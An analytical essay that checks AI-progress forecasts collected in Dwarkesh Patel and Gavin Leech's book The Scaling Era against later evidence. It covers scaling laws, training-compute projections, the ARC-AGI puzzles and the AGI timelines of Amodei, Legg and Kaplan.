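# The Scaling Era (2025) as a record of AI forecasts

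## What the book contains and how it was edited

*The Scaling Era* (2025), by Dwarkesh Patel with Gavin Leech, is a collection of interview excerpts about artificial intelligence. Stripe Press released it first as an e-book and later in hardback. Most of the text comes from Patel's podcast, the Dwarkesh Podcast, whose guests include the heads of the largest AI companies, researchers at those companies, and some economists and independent writers. Many guests predicted how far AI would advance and how soon, and enough time has passed to check some of these predictions.

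Patel started the podcast in mid-2020, while a student at the University of Texas at Austin, and named it The Lunar Society after the eighteenth-century Birmingham club of industrialists and natural philosophers. According to *Between Hype and History*, a review essay in the Spring 2026 issue of American Affairs, the early guests were mostly academics and authors, AI gradually became the main topic, and a series of famous guests from the field appeared in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Patel has never worked for an AI company. Leech, a machine learning researcher who co-founded the research consultancy Arb, was formerly the podcast's head of research.

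### The ideas the guests take for granted

A language model learns to predict text and stores what it learns in a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Scaling means improving such models by using more computation, more data and larger models. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to train one model. In Bankless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, a 2025 podcast interview about the book, Patel said that training compute for the leading systems had grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Nine years at that rate multiplies it by roughly 260,000.

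A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's prediction error and its size, data and training compute. Researchers train a series of increasingly large models and plot their error against compute. The points lie close to a smooth curve, which researchers can extend to predict a larger model's error before training it. In the simplest version, the error L depends on the compute C as L = aC^(−b), with a and b fitted to the measurements, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published the best-known results between 2020 and 2022.

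The curve forecasts prediction error, but most people want to know about abilities. Patel told Bankless that a model that predicts scientific papers and computer code very well must have learned some science and some coding. That argument has held up, but it goes beyond what the curve measures, and it can't be used to predict which ability will appear at which level of error. There is also no agreed explanation for why the curves are so regular. "I don't think we understand," Patel told Bankless, after putting the question to many researchers.

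In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or coding problems and receives a reward for good results. The "reasoning models" that followed from late 2024 work through a problem at length before answering, and much of their skill comes from reinforcement learning.

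### Eight chapters cut from about twenty interviews

The chapters are Scaling, Evals (tests of what models can do), Internals (what goes on inside them), Safety, Inputs, Impact, Explosion (AI speeding up AI research) and Timelines. Each opens with an introduction by the editors, followed by a dozen or so interview excerpts, which Patel and Leech grouped by question rather than by speaker or date. The speaker can change every page or two. According to page references in American Affairs, the discussion of why scaling works quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on page 23, his co-founder Jared Kaplan on page 24, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever on page 26 and the researcher Carl Shulman, discussing biological evolution, on page 27.

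The editors added a good deal of teaching material to the fragments: a primer, marginal definitions, footnotes, a glossary, and an appendix of essays. The appendix includes Patel's own "Will Scaling Work?" and "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods relying on raw computation have repeatedly outperformed attempts to build human knowledge into AI systems. Reviewers disagree about whether a newcomer can follow it all. On the book's Goodreads page, a critic complained of undefined terms, and Leech replied that there are 140 definitions. The reviewer in American Affairs admired the teaching material but found the text denser than many of the original interviews.

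Arena's magazine review, *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*, gives November 2024 as the cutoff for the contents. The e-book came out on 25 March 2025, and booksellers' listings for Patel's hardback give 8 October 2025, which agrees with American Affairs. Goodreads gives 1 July 2025, and an early trade listing gave 29 July for a paperback, but both look like planned dates that were not met. The conversations therefore apparently stop in 2024, although the subtitle runs to 2025, and the newest material was almost a year old when the hardback appeared. Within days of the e-book's release, the blogger saahityaedams (2025) noted in *The Scaling Era Book Review* that it doesn't cover reasoning models or the Chinese company DeepSeek, which were in the news that winter.

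The publisher's description lists interviewees including Amodei, Sutskever, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Reviews also mention Shulman, the economist Tyler Cowen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, and François Chollet. American Affairs adds Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which seems to conflict with the cutoff because Patel's interview with him came out in February 2025. Either the editors added him late or the reviewer was thinking of the podcast.

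Sources also disagree about which interviews are new. The publisher's description of Patel's book lists unpublished interviews with Kaplan and with Ajeya Cotra, then a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Leech, on Goodreads, names Cotra and John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder. The publisher is almost certainly right. On launch day, Patel said in *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode, that the book had two unreleased interviews, and he named Kaplan's as one of them. His podcast had already released a long interview with Schulman in May 2024. Readers can therefore compare the Schulman excerpts with the full conversation, but the Kaplan and Cotra interviews are available only as excerpts in the book.

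### What makes a forecast checkable

A statement about the future is checkable if it includes a definite claim, a date, a probability, and a resolution criterion, which is an observable test of whether the claim came true. People talking for three hours seldom supply all four. They most easily leave out the probability, and without it a single failed prediction is hard to interpret, because a speaker who gave something a 30% chance wasn't wrong if it didn't happen.

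One of Kaplan's remarks comes closer than most to a checkable forecast. Arena reports from the book that he put the training run that would produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the mental work people do) at 10^29 or 10^30 FLOP. That is ten thousand to a hundred thousand times the 10^25 that Arena gives for the largest models of the time. He expected to get there by 2030, with a 10 to 30% chance that he was "just kind of nuts". That date has not yet passed. The forecast combines two claims, that someone will carry out a run of that size and that the run will produce AGI. Outsiders can estimate whether the run has happened, but whether it produces AGI depends on what Kaplan counts as AGI. It isn't clear which claim the odds apply to.

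Leech's own forecasting has the same problem. In Pathways to Progress' *What a Single AI Benchmark Result Actually Costs*, a session with a reading group on 15 February 2026, he gave "perhaps a 15 percent chance that the bubble pops within eighteen months". The odds and the deadline, mid-August 2027, are clear, but it is unclear whether a fall in share prices would count or whether there would have to be bankruptcies. (This forecast postdates the book.) In the same session, Leech made the fair criticism that Amodei's expectation of a Nobel-level model within twelve months was "frustratingly vague".

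Arranging the conversations by theme makes some of these problems worse, especially for dates. A chapter can place two forecasts of "in three years" side by side even though one was made in 2023 and falls due in 2026, while the other was made in 2024 and falls due in 2027. A short excerpt can also leave out an assumption that host and guest agreed on earlier, such as continued funding, or a hedge, since a guest who begins by admitting to wild uncertainty may sound quite sure by the second hour. The resolution criteria were already vague because each interviewee defines AGI differently, as a footnote to the last chapter acknowledges. For nearly everyone in the book, readers can recover the missing assumptions and hedges from the published transcript and date the forecast from the day of the conversation.

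Even the transcript of an interview may be edited. Branwen explains in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* that he and Patel talked for several hours in August 2024, then rearranged some of the questions, cut padding and added links. Branwen wanted no recording released, so Patel re-enacted the conversation on video with a friend, and the episode came out that November. Its forecasts are therefore about three months older than its publication date. Branwen's own online copy also includes bracketed comments that he added later and did not make in the 2024 conversation. His case is unusual, because most other guests appear in recordings, which readers can use to check a doubtful line.

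### Whose forecasts got in

In *AMA*, Patel says that he picks guests by asking whether he wants to spend one to two weeks reading everything they have written, and that he turns down influential people who fail that test. He does not claim that his guests are a representative sample of opinion. He also says that many of his questions come from a group chat and meetings with friends. Two of these friends, Douglas and Trenton Bricken, work at Anthropic and appear in the book. This makes the questions unusually well informed, but they draw on a small group of people.

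A mostly admiring review in American Affairs names two people missing from the book. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that large language models are a dead end, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that scaling will run into fundamental limits. Without them, the main dissenter is Chollet, who doubts that current models are truly intelligent. He created ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test whether a system can handle problems unlike those it has seen. Cowen dissents about the economic effects, expecting bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy to prevent most of the growth that AI might otherwise bring.

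The reviewer counts the speakers' disagreements in their favour, reasoning that mere hype would have produced more uniformity. This seems only half right. One guest may expect AGI in five years and another in fifteen, but both assume that the present line of work leads there. They will all be wrong if that assumption fails, and many will look prescient for the same reason if it holds. Readers can therefore use the book to judge how well this group forecast, but not whether it forecast better than the sceptics, because the best-known sceptics had no chance to give their own numbers in it.

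Leech has given two answers to such complaints, and they support different conclusions. On Goodreads he calls the words "oral history" in the title a "protective amulet, an admission of fragility and modesty". On that view, the book records what some people thought at a certain time, and the absence of a critic is a limit of the genre. But he told the Pathways to Progress group that one purpose of the book was to suggest that "we should largely take these companies at their word". The choice of speakers can bias the case for that thesis.

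The two are easier to reconcile in context. Leech was answering a question about profits, and he wanted people to believe that the companies mean what they say about their goals, especially the goal of building a system that improves itself. He was much less confident that they will succeed. He told the same group that lab leaders "have strong incentives, and they have been wrong before", and that their claims need justification like anyone else's. By that reasoning, readers should believe Amodei about what Anthropic is trying to do, but check his claims about when it will happen. That rule is sensible, but a page of excerpts does little to help readers apply it, because chief executives often state a plan and a prediction in the same sentence.

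### The line about Google's code

The "oral history" defence applies to what the guests say, but it applies less to the editors' own statements. The sharpest dispute over the book's accuracy concerns one of these: "At Google, LLMs now complete 50 percent of code characters." (LLMs are large language models.) In May 2025 a Goodreads reviewer, Mindaugas Mozūras, cited this as an example of misrepresentation in the service of hype. He compared it with its source, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024), a June 2024 company blog post by two Google engineers. The post reported that programmers accepted 37% of the tool's suggestions, "assisting in the completion of 50% of code characters".

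Leech took the objection to be that only 37% of the 50% ended up in the code, which would make the true figure about 18%. Mozūras doesn't give that number and only puts the two sentences next to each other. The calculation is a natural reading of his complaint, but it is wrong, because Chandra and Tabachnyk define the share as A / (A + M), where A is the number of characters in suggestions that programmers accepted and M is the number they typed by hand. Somebody who types 500 characters and accepts another 500 scores 50%, however many suggestions they ignored. The 37% separately measures accepted suggestions as a fraction of those that stayed on screen for more than 750 milliseconds while the programmer was not typing. Multiplying the two would discount for rejection twice. Leech concedes that the sentence is unclear and says the graph supports his reading, which it does.

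Even so, the book's sentence is not a good one. The formula leaves out pasted text, which is a large omission in programming. If a third of all new characters came from pasting, the tool's share would drop from 50% to 33%. The formula also doesn't account for accepted characters that somebody later deletes. The tool was inline completion, which offers to finish what a programmer has begun to write, and Chandra and Tabachnyk say that people still had to spend time reviewing its suggestions. "Complete" is accurate for a reader who knows all this, but other readers will probably think that AI was writing half of Google's software in 2024.

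Later in 2024, Google said that AI generated about 25% of its new code, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, an industry newsletter, highlighted Google's qualification that this code was "reviewed and accepted by engineers". By 2026 the figure had reached 75%, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Putting the earlier 50% figure at the start of this series would suggest that AI's share of Google's code fell by half during 2024, but the difference comes from a change in what Google counted.

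## Forecasts that larger training runs would keep improving AI

A forecast that scaling will continue can mean that prediction error will keep falling, that lower error will bring useful abilities, or that companies will be able to supply the data, chips, electricity and money. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Amodei gave a view on all three in August 2023, in *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He told Patel it was "very unlikely" that the scaling laws would just stop, which was a claim about prediction error. He also said that the curves had started to bend, though measured performance was still rising steadily.

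He was much less confident about forecasting specific abilities. He compared prediction error to average weather, which is easy to forecast, and a specific ability to the weather on a particular day. In arithmetic, a model's chance of a right answer may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand while it still fails nearly every question, so the skill seems to appear suddenly. He guessed that data "will not be a blocker" and expected spending on the largest models to rise about 100-fold, but gave no date for either.

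The remark about data is probably in the book, because Patel quotes it in "Will Scaling Work?", an essay in the appendix. The interview is the only known source for the other forecasts.

Amodei also told Patel that if a much bigger 2024 model was no better than its predecessor, he would blame the training objective. Predicting the next word gives weight to every word, but in difficult programming a few rare ones may matter far more than the rest. Developers would then have to turn to some kind of reinforcement learning, which would slow them down because somebody has to design the rewards. He didn't expect this to happen, but it describes fairly well what the industry went through over the next two years.

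### Patel's debate with himself

Patel wrote *Will scaling work?* in late 2023 as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic estimates that a model able to write a convincing scientific paper would need 10^35 FLOP of training, about a billion times more than the largest models of the time. Efficient training splits extra compute between a bigger model and more data, so the main obstacle is a shortage of data. The Skeptic estimates that training would need 100,000 times more data than is available. Models could generate their own training data, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself, but there is no equivalent of winning or losing to show whether a new line of reasoning is correct.

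The Believer replies that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute, and that a trend this regular deserves some trust. Reinforcement learning also gets easier as models improve. Once a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, developers can reward those successes, and the rate may then rise to 10% and later to 90%.

Patel put a 70% probability on scaling, better algorithms and better hardware together producing AGI by 2040, and gave the Skeptic's view the other 30%. That deadline is far off, but the Believer's account of reinforcement learning has held up well, since it roughly matches how reasoning models were developed a year later. The Skeptic's reply, that nobody had used reinforcement learning to increase a model's underlying abilities, is harder to settle. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay on computing trends,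 cites signs that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the model already had from pre-training. If so, the gains will run out unless pre-training also improves.

### Chollet and the ARC puzzles

Chollet disputed the link between lower error and real ability. On 11 June 2024 he told Patel, in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that the usual benchmarks test memory. In his account, a language model stores a huge number of small procedures. Given a school maths problem, it retrieves the procedure that fits and fills in the new numbers. A person facing an unfamiliar problem can build a new procedure from parts of old ones, which is much harder. Scaling adds more stored procedures, so the model becomes more skilled and more useful, but in his view no more intelligent.

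Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to separate the two. Each gives a few pairs of small grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules need only ideas a small child has, such as counting and symmetry, and each puzzle is new. Chollet said that ordinary people scored about 85% and that language models without special help got 1 or 2%. The researcher Jack Cole had reached 35% with a small model by training it on millions of generated puzzles, then a little more on every test puzzle. Chollet thought this last step was the important one, because an ordinary model does not change while people use it.

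Patel had a good counterexample in Google's Gemini 1.5 model, which could translate into a language with fewer than 200 speakers after Google gave it a grammar book and dictionary, although the language was not in its training data. He also asked whether a language model might score 80% on ARC within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical", though he didn't rule it out.

Six months later, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with far more computation. The programmer Simon Willison called it a breakthrough on his blog and linked to Chollet's article on the result. Leech told Pathways to Progress that OpenAI reportedly spent about $3 million on one evaluation of around 1,000 grids, or about $3,000 a grid.

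Chollet's forecast was therefore wrong, but the result doesn't refute his argument, because o3 was not simply a larger version of GPT-4. It worked through each puzzle at length before answering, which is close to the adaptation he said was missing. Patel had told him that many believers in scaling expected to add something like this on top of a large model without much trouble. Chollet answered that it was "not a straightforward thing" and that it was everything. The believers were right about how soon it would come, though more pre-training alone was not enough, as Chollet had argued. The interview is the only source for the 80% exchange.

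### GPT-4.5 and the turn to reinforcement learning

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Like earlier models, it learned mainly by predicting text, but it was bigger. Patel told Bankless that it "didn't pass muster" and that OpenAI withdrew it because bigger models cost more to run as well as to train. A year after the release, Leech agreed on Pathways to Progress that it was a disappointment, though he said it made fewer factual errors and wrote a little more cleanly. He added that the models current at that time were pre-trained at a smaller scale.

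Neither complaint is about prediction error. GPT-4.5's error may have been exactly what the scaling law predicted, and the model could still have been a poor product because the improvement was too small to justify the price. So the episode is evidence against the assumption that lower error leads to useful ability, at least at that price, but it provides little evidence about Amodei's claim that the curves would not suddenly stop. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that pre-training was still producing gains. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders can't easily check because the leading companies now publish few of their curves.

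By then most of the excitement was about reinforcement learning, and one of Amodei's 2023 remarks looks weakest on this subject. Patel had asked whether models would stop losing their way on long tasks. Amodei answered that this would depend on reinforcement learning and that he didn't expect it "to require a substantial amount of additional compute". In 2026 he said that performance rises log-linearly with the length of such training, on mathematics contests and on a wide variety of other tasks. This means that each equal gain requires multiplying the amount of training by the same factor. If ten times as much training adds ten points to a score, adding another ten takes a hundred times the original amount.

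OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that companies apparently used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. His only source was what people said on Twitter, but his explanation makes sense. A model may take thousands of steps to attempt a long task, and it learns rather little from the single grade at the end.

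Amodei was right about the method but, on the natural reading of his words, wrong about how much compute it would take. Reinforcement learning now uses a lot of compute compared with pre-training, but it hasn't required the enormous totals that some people expected, which partly supports him. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. That is only ten times the figure Arena gives for the largest models when the book was finished, though a commenter pointed out that the very largest Claude models may have used more.

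### Data, electricity and money

Sutskever was more careful than Amodei about data. On 27 March 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why next-token prediction could surpass human intelligence*, he said that the data situation was "still quite good" but that data would run out one day, and that developers would need other ways to improve models by then. He also told Patel that models reasoned much better when they could "think out loud", and that special training would improve this further. He gave no dates, but both remarks fit what came later. The remarks come from the interview, and reviews of *The Scaling Era* don't show whether Patel and Leech included them in the book.

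There is still unused text to train on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI computing, estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words. Zuckerberg told Patel on 18 April 2024 that Meta had trained a mid-sized Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that the model was still improving at the end, which surprised the company. But much of the web's text is poor, so the usable part is far smaller.

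Many people at the large companies now say that a shortage of human data no longer matters, because they can use compute to have models generate data. Leech doubts this. He told Pathways to Progress that learning from good human writing is still more valuable, and that it would be hard to repeat the years when each model trained on ten times more human data than the last. He pointed to companies worth billions of dollars that only produce human data for training. This is decent evidence that synthetic data is not yet a full substitute, but it doesn't show that a shortage of human data has stopped anyone. Amodei's guess has held so far, helped by the change in method that Sutskever thought would be necessary.

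Zuckerberg was more worried about electricity. He expected companies to run short of energy before money, because power plants and transmission lines need permits that take years. Large data centres then drew 50 to 150 megawatts. Nobody had built one of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and he said the first one was "not going to be next year", meaning 2025. The interview is again the only source for this forecast. Meta planned its first gigawatt cluster, Prometheus, for 2026, so on that evidence he was right about the date.

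Zuckerberg was probably too pessimistic about the delays, though. When the local grid couldn't supply enough power, Meta arranged for two 200-megawatt gas plants on the site, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and linked several sites by fast network connections. Leech says Google, too, has learned to spread one training run over data centres kilometres apart, which Zuckerberg had called a "big question". By November 2026 the largest AI data centre in the world was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

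Spending on the largest training runs is about halfway to the hundredfold rise Amodei forecast, measured on a logarithmic scale. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive training run costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. These estimates run to hundreds of millions of dollars and cover the hardware and energy for a single run. At the same pace, spending would reach a hundred times the GPT-4 level around the end of 2029. The forecast can't be proven wrong because it has no deadline, but spending is on course to reach the forecast level within a reasonable time.

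### Kaplan's number

Kaplan forecast an AGI training run of 10^29 or 10^30 FLOP by 2030, which is specific enough for readers to check the arithmetic. He was still using that date two weeks after the e-book came out, in a talk at the Perimeter Institute in Canada titled *Human Level AI by 2030* (Kaplan, 2025).

The number of years needed is log(target ÷ start) ÷ log(yearly growth). Starting from Arena's 10^25 FLOP and growing fourfold each year, training compute would reach 10^29 FLOP in 6.6 years and 10^30 in 8.3 years. Counting from the book's cutoff in November 2024, both dates fall after 2030.

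That starting point is now too low. In July 2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimated that the compute used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. The answer also depends on the date from which growth is counted. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, but if nobody has trained a larger model since, the count should start from today.

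| Starting point | Growth per year | Reaches 10^29 FLOP | Reaches 10^30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, November 2024 | 4 times | mid-2031 | early 2033 |
| 5 × 10^26, July 2025 | 4 times | spring 2029 | about January 2031 |
| 5 × 10^26, July 2025 | 5 times | autumn 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 5 × 10^26, December 2026 | 4 times | autumn 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 5 × 10^26, December 2026 | 5 times | spring 2030 | late summer 2031 |

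The lower figure is therefore within reach by the end of 2030, but the higher one would require nearly everything to go well. Epoch AI's separate projection of chip supply is slightly more favorable to Kaplan's forecast. The chips available by 2030 could support a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30, though the projection doesn't cover whether anyone would pay for such a run.

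All of these calculations assume that growth continues at the same rate, and Patel doesn't believe it can. In a 2025 Bankless interview about the book, he said that fourfold yearly growth would have to end by 2028, or 2030 at the latest, because the industry would run short of energy and of capacity at the most advanced chip factories, and because training would take up too much of the economy's output. That deadline has not passed yet, but the trends mostly support him. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the largest run grows fivefold each year while the total grows 3.3-fold, the run's share of the total rises by about half every year, which can't go on for long.

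New capacity is growing more slowly still. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest run grew at that rate from now on, it would not reach 10^29 until about the autumn of 2032. Epoch AI also estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018. Developers can't lengthen runs forever, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date when it is finished. Epoch AI thinks the end of this trend could slow growth after 2027.

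The weaker part of Kaplan's forecast may be the assumption that we know how much compute AGI requires. In the same book, Patel's Skeptic estimated that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 FLOP, at least 100,000 times Kaplan's figure. If training compute grows fourfold each year, closing that gap would take eight years or more. Anthropic's disclosure points the other way, suggesting that developers can build leading models with a thousandth of the compute Kaplan had in mind. AGI could arrive well before anyone trains a model with 10^29 FLOP, or a run of that size could fail to produce it.

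### Sutskever's change of view

In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and said that research was now returning, "just with big computers". He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, because models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He suspected that companies make models' poor generalisation worse by designing their reinforcement learning tasks with the benchmarks in mind.

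Three months later Amodei told Patel that nothing fundamental had changed. In a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he had argued that clever new methods matter little compared with the amount of compute, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and numerical stability. Pre-training and reinforcement learning both fit the hypothesis. He recalled that GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, generalised badly, and that GPT-2 did better after OpenAI trained it on text from all over the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as companies extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

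Amodei and Sutskever agree on more than the titles of their interviews suggest. Amodei accepts that models need trillions of words when people need far fewer. He calls this a genuine puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter. Sutskever accepts that reinforcement learning is scaling. They disagree about whether training on a wide enough range of tasks will carry over to tasks nobody trained for. Amodei says he already sees this happening, including on work whose answers can't be checked automatically.

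The evidence from 2026 does not fit either of their views well. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in November, as Bogaart and colleagues report, so the current approach has not stalled. But if most Claude models, including some that were the best of their time, used less compute than Grok 4 had in 2025, then a good part of the improvement came from better data and better methods. Better data is on Amodei's list, but he said new methods would matter little. Sutskever's hundredfold claim cannot be tested until there is a run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which would come in late 2028 at the earliest if compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4's level.

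## Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive and what it would do to the economy

The last and shortest chapter of *The Scaling Era* collects the guests' answers about when they expect AGI. American Affairs reports that the answers run from 2025 to 2040 and that some guests declined to give one. Patel and Leech admit, in a footnote that Arena quotes, that each guest means something different by AGI. This makes it hard to accept the American Affairs reviewer's description of the chapter as an "apples-to-apples comparison".

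Definitions of AGI can differ a great deal even within one company, as they do between DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis. Legg counts as AGI a machine that can do the mental work people typically do. Hassabis wants a system that could come up with relativity from what Einstein knew, and in 2025 he thought it was three to five years away, according to jessicata's LessWrong collection of that year's predictions. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) recounts how, in autumn 2026, an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Hassabis would not call that system AGI, because he asks for new conjectures as well as proofs. It doesn't meet Legg's definition either if it fails at things an ordinary office worker can do.

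Transcripts and reviews confirm four forecasts with dates from the years the book covers. Amodei gave his in an August 2023 interview with Patel, and Legg gave his in an interview with Patel that October, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder) — 2028 AGI, superhuman alignment, new architectures*. Kaplan's is in the book, according to Arena. The fourth is Patel's own. A host of the Bankless show Limitless Podcast read it back to him when he discussed the book there in July 2025.

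| Speaker and date | What would arrive | Forecast | Fallen due? | Shown to be in the book? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | A model that seems like a generally well-educated person for an hour | "Could" come in two or three years; no probability | Yes, in August 2026 | No, interview only |
| Legg, October 2023 | A machine that does the mental work people typically can | 50% by 2028 | No | No, interview only |
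| Kaplan, by November 2024 | AGI from a training run of 10^29 or 10^30 FLOP | By 2030, with a 10 to 30% chance of being "nuts" | No | Yes |
| Patel, by 2025 | AGI, with no test given | 60% by 2040 | No | Yes |

Neither review names the guest who answered 2025. It may have been Amodei, since two years from August 2023 would fit.

### Amodei's well-educated human

Patel asked Amodei when AI would reach roughly human level, and Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He said a model that could pass for a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation "could happen in two or three years", unless companies or governments slowed development for safety. He added that such a model might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy, and that the timing of those later steps was "murky".

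Patel asked how a machine could pass for an educated person and still not replace one at work. Amodei answered partly that an AI company gains little from a worker who is slightly better than average at everything, because it needs something strong enough to speed up its best thousand experts. He also expected friction in adoption, because even if a chatbot could in principle do everything a customer service department does, somebody would still have to fit it into the company and work out how the staff would use it. He said many customers were rushing to adopt the models but using them far less efficiently than they could.

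In February 2026 Patel told Amodei, "You were right." Patel was still dissatisfied, because he had expected the kind of system Amodei had forecast to automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had warned against that expectation in the same answer that contained the forecast.

The forecast deserves slightly less credit than Patel gave it. He remembered Amodei saying that people "should expect" such systems, but the transcript has "could", which is much weaker. Patel also judged the models by his own impression rather than a formal test. A few minutes earlier in the 2023 conversation, Amodei had listed several thresholds, including AI taking over research and doing the economic work of an average person, and said he suspected they would "all come within a few years". That prediction is much closer to what Patel had hoped for, and it hasn't come true yet.

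In 2025 Amodei was again saying two to three years, but for a much more capable system than before, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected this in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which is sceptical of the date. Anthropic describes a system that would match or exceed the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, operate any software a person uses for digital work, and carry on with a task for days or weeks.

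That window is now open and will close within months. Amodei had already widened it a little in February 2026. He repeated 2026 or 2027 as a hunch, but gave a 50% chance of arrival in one to three years, which runs to February 2029, and a 90% chance within ten years. He also said that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it. By that test it has not arrived. Models' performance in mathematics fits Anthropic's description well, but Patel still judged current models worse than people at almost everything in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026).

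### Legg's even odds

Legg told Patel in October 2023 that no single benchmark could show that AGI had arrived. He would want a very broad set of tests covering the mental tasks people can do. Once a system passed them, he would invite people to look for any task that humans can typically manage and the machine can't. If they tried hard and failed, he would say, "Okay, we're probably there." He gave this a 50% chance by 2028, evidently meaning the end of that year, because he joked that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong.

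In December 2025 Shane Legg gave the same odds and the same year for what he now called "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he defines it as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be in the early 2030s if the first date holds.

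The two definitions are nearly the same, although the word "minimal" suggests a lower standard. Legg's 2023 definition already required only what people can typically do. If anything, the test is now stricter, because the people looking for weaknesses get months and access to every detail of the system.

Keeping the date fixed also meant that Legg had become more optimistic. In 2011 he published his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. Counted in years from 2011, the curve's halfway point, the date by which AGI has even odds of arriving, is about 2027. Each year that passes without AGI rules out some of the early dates and moves the halfway point later. By October 2023 it would have moved to about 2029, almost exactly what Legg told Patel. By December 2025 it would have moved to 2030 or 2031, but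 Legg was still saying 2028.

Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 will be difficult to judge when the date arrives, because it will score the same whether or not AGI has arrived. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Legg will score (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 if AGI arrives by then and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% would score 0.01 if AGI arrives by then and 0.81 if it doesn't.

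So the outcome can't improve or damage Legg's own score, and showing that he is well calibrated would take many forecasts at 50%, about half of which came true. The outcome can still affect how he compares with other forecasters. A sceptic who gave 10% would score clearly better than Legg if 2028 passed without AGI, and much worse if AGI arrived by then. By the same arithmetic, Amodei's one-to-three-year hunch can't help or hurt his score, but his 90% forecast for ten years could hurt it considerably.

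### Learning on the job

Legg also told Patel that he thought language models lacked episodic memory, which lets people hear a name today and remember it tomorrow. A model learns quickly from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and very slowly from training, which changes its parameters. Episodic memory falls between the two. Legg thought models would need a new design to have it, but he saw no great obstacle.

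Patel later made this gap central to his own view. In a June essay, Patel (2025) argued that companies were holding back from AI because models did not keep learning on the job, not because managers were stodgy. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated the results five out of ten. A human editor might start at that level too, but would improve over months by noticing mistakes and learning what the audience liked, whereas a model improved within a session and then forgot everything. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes.

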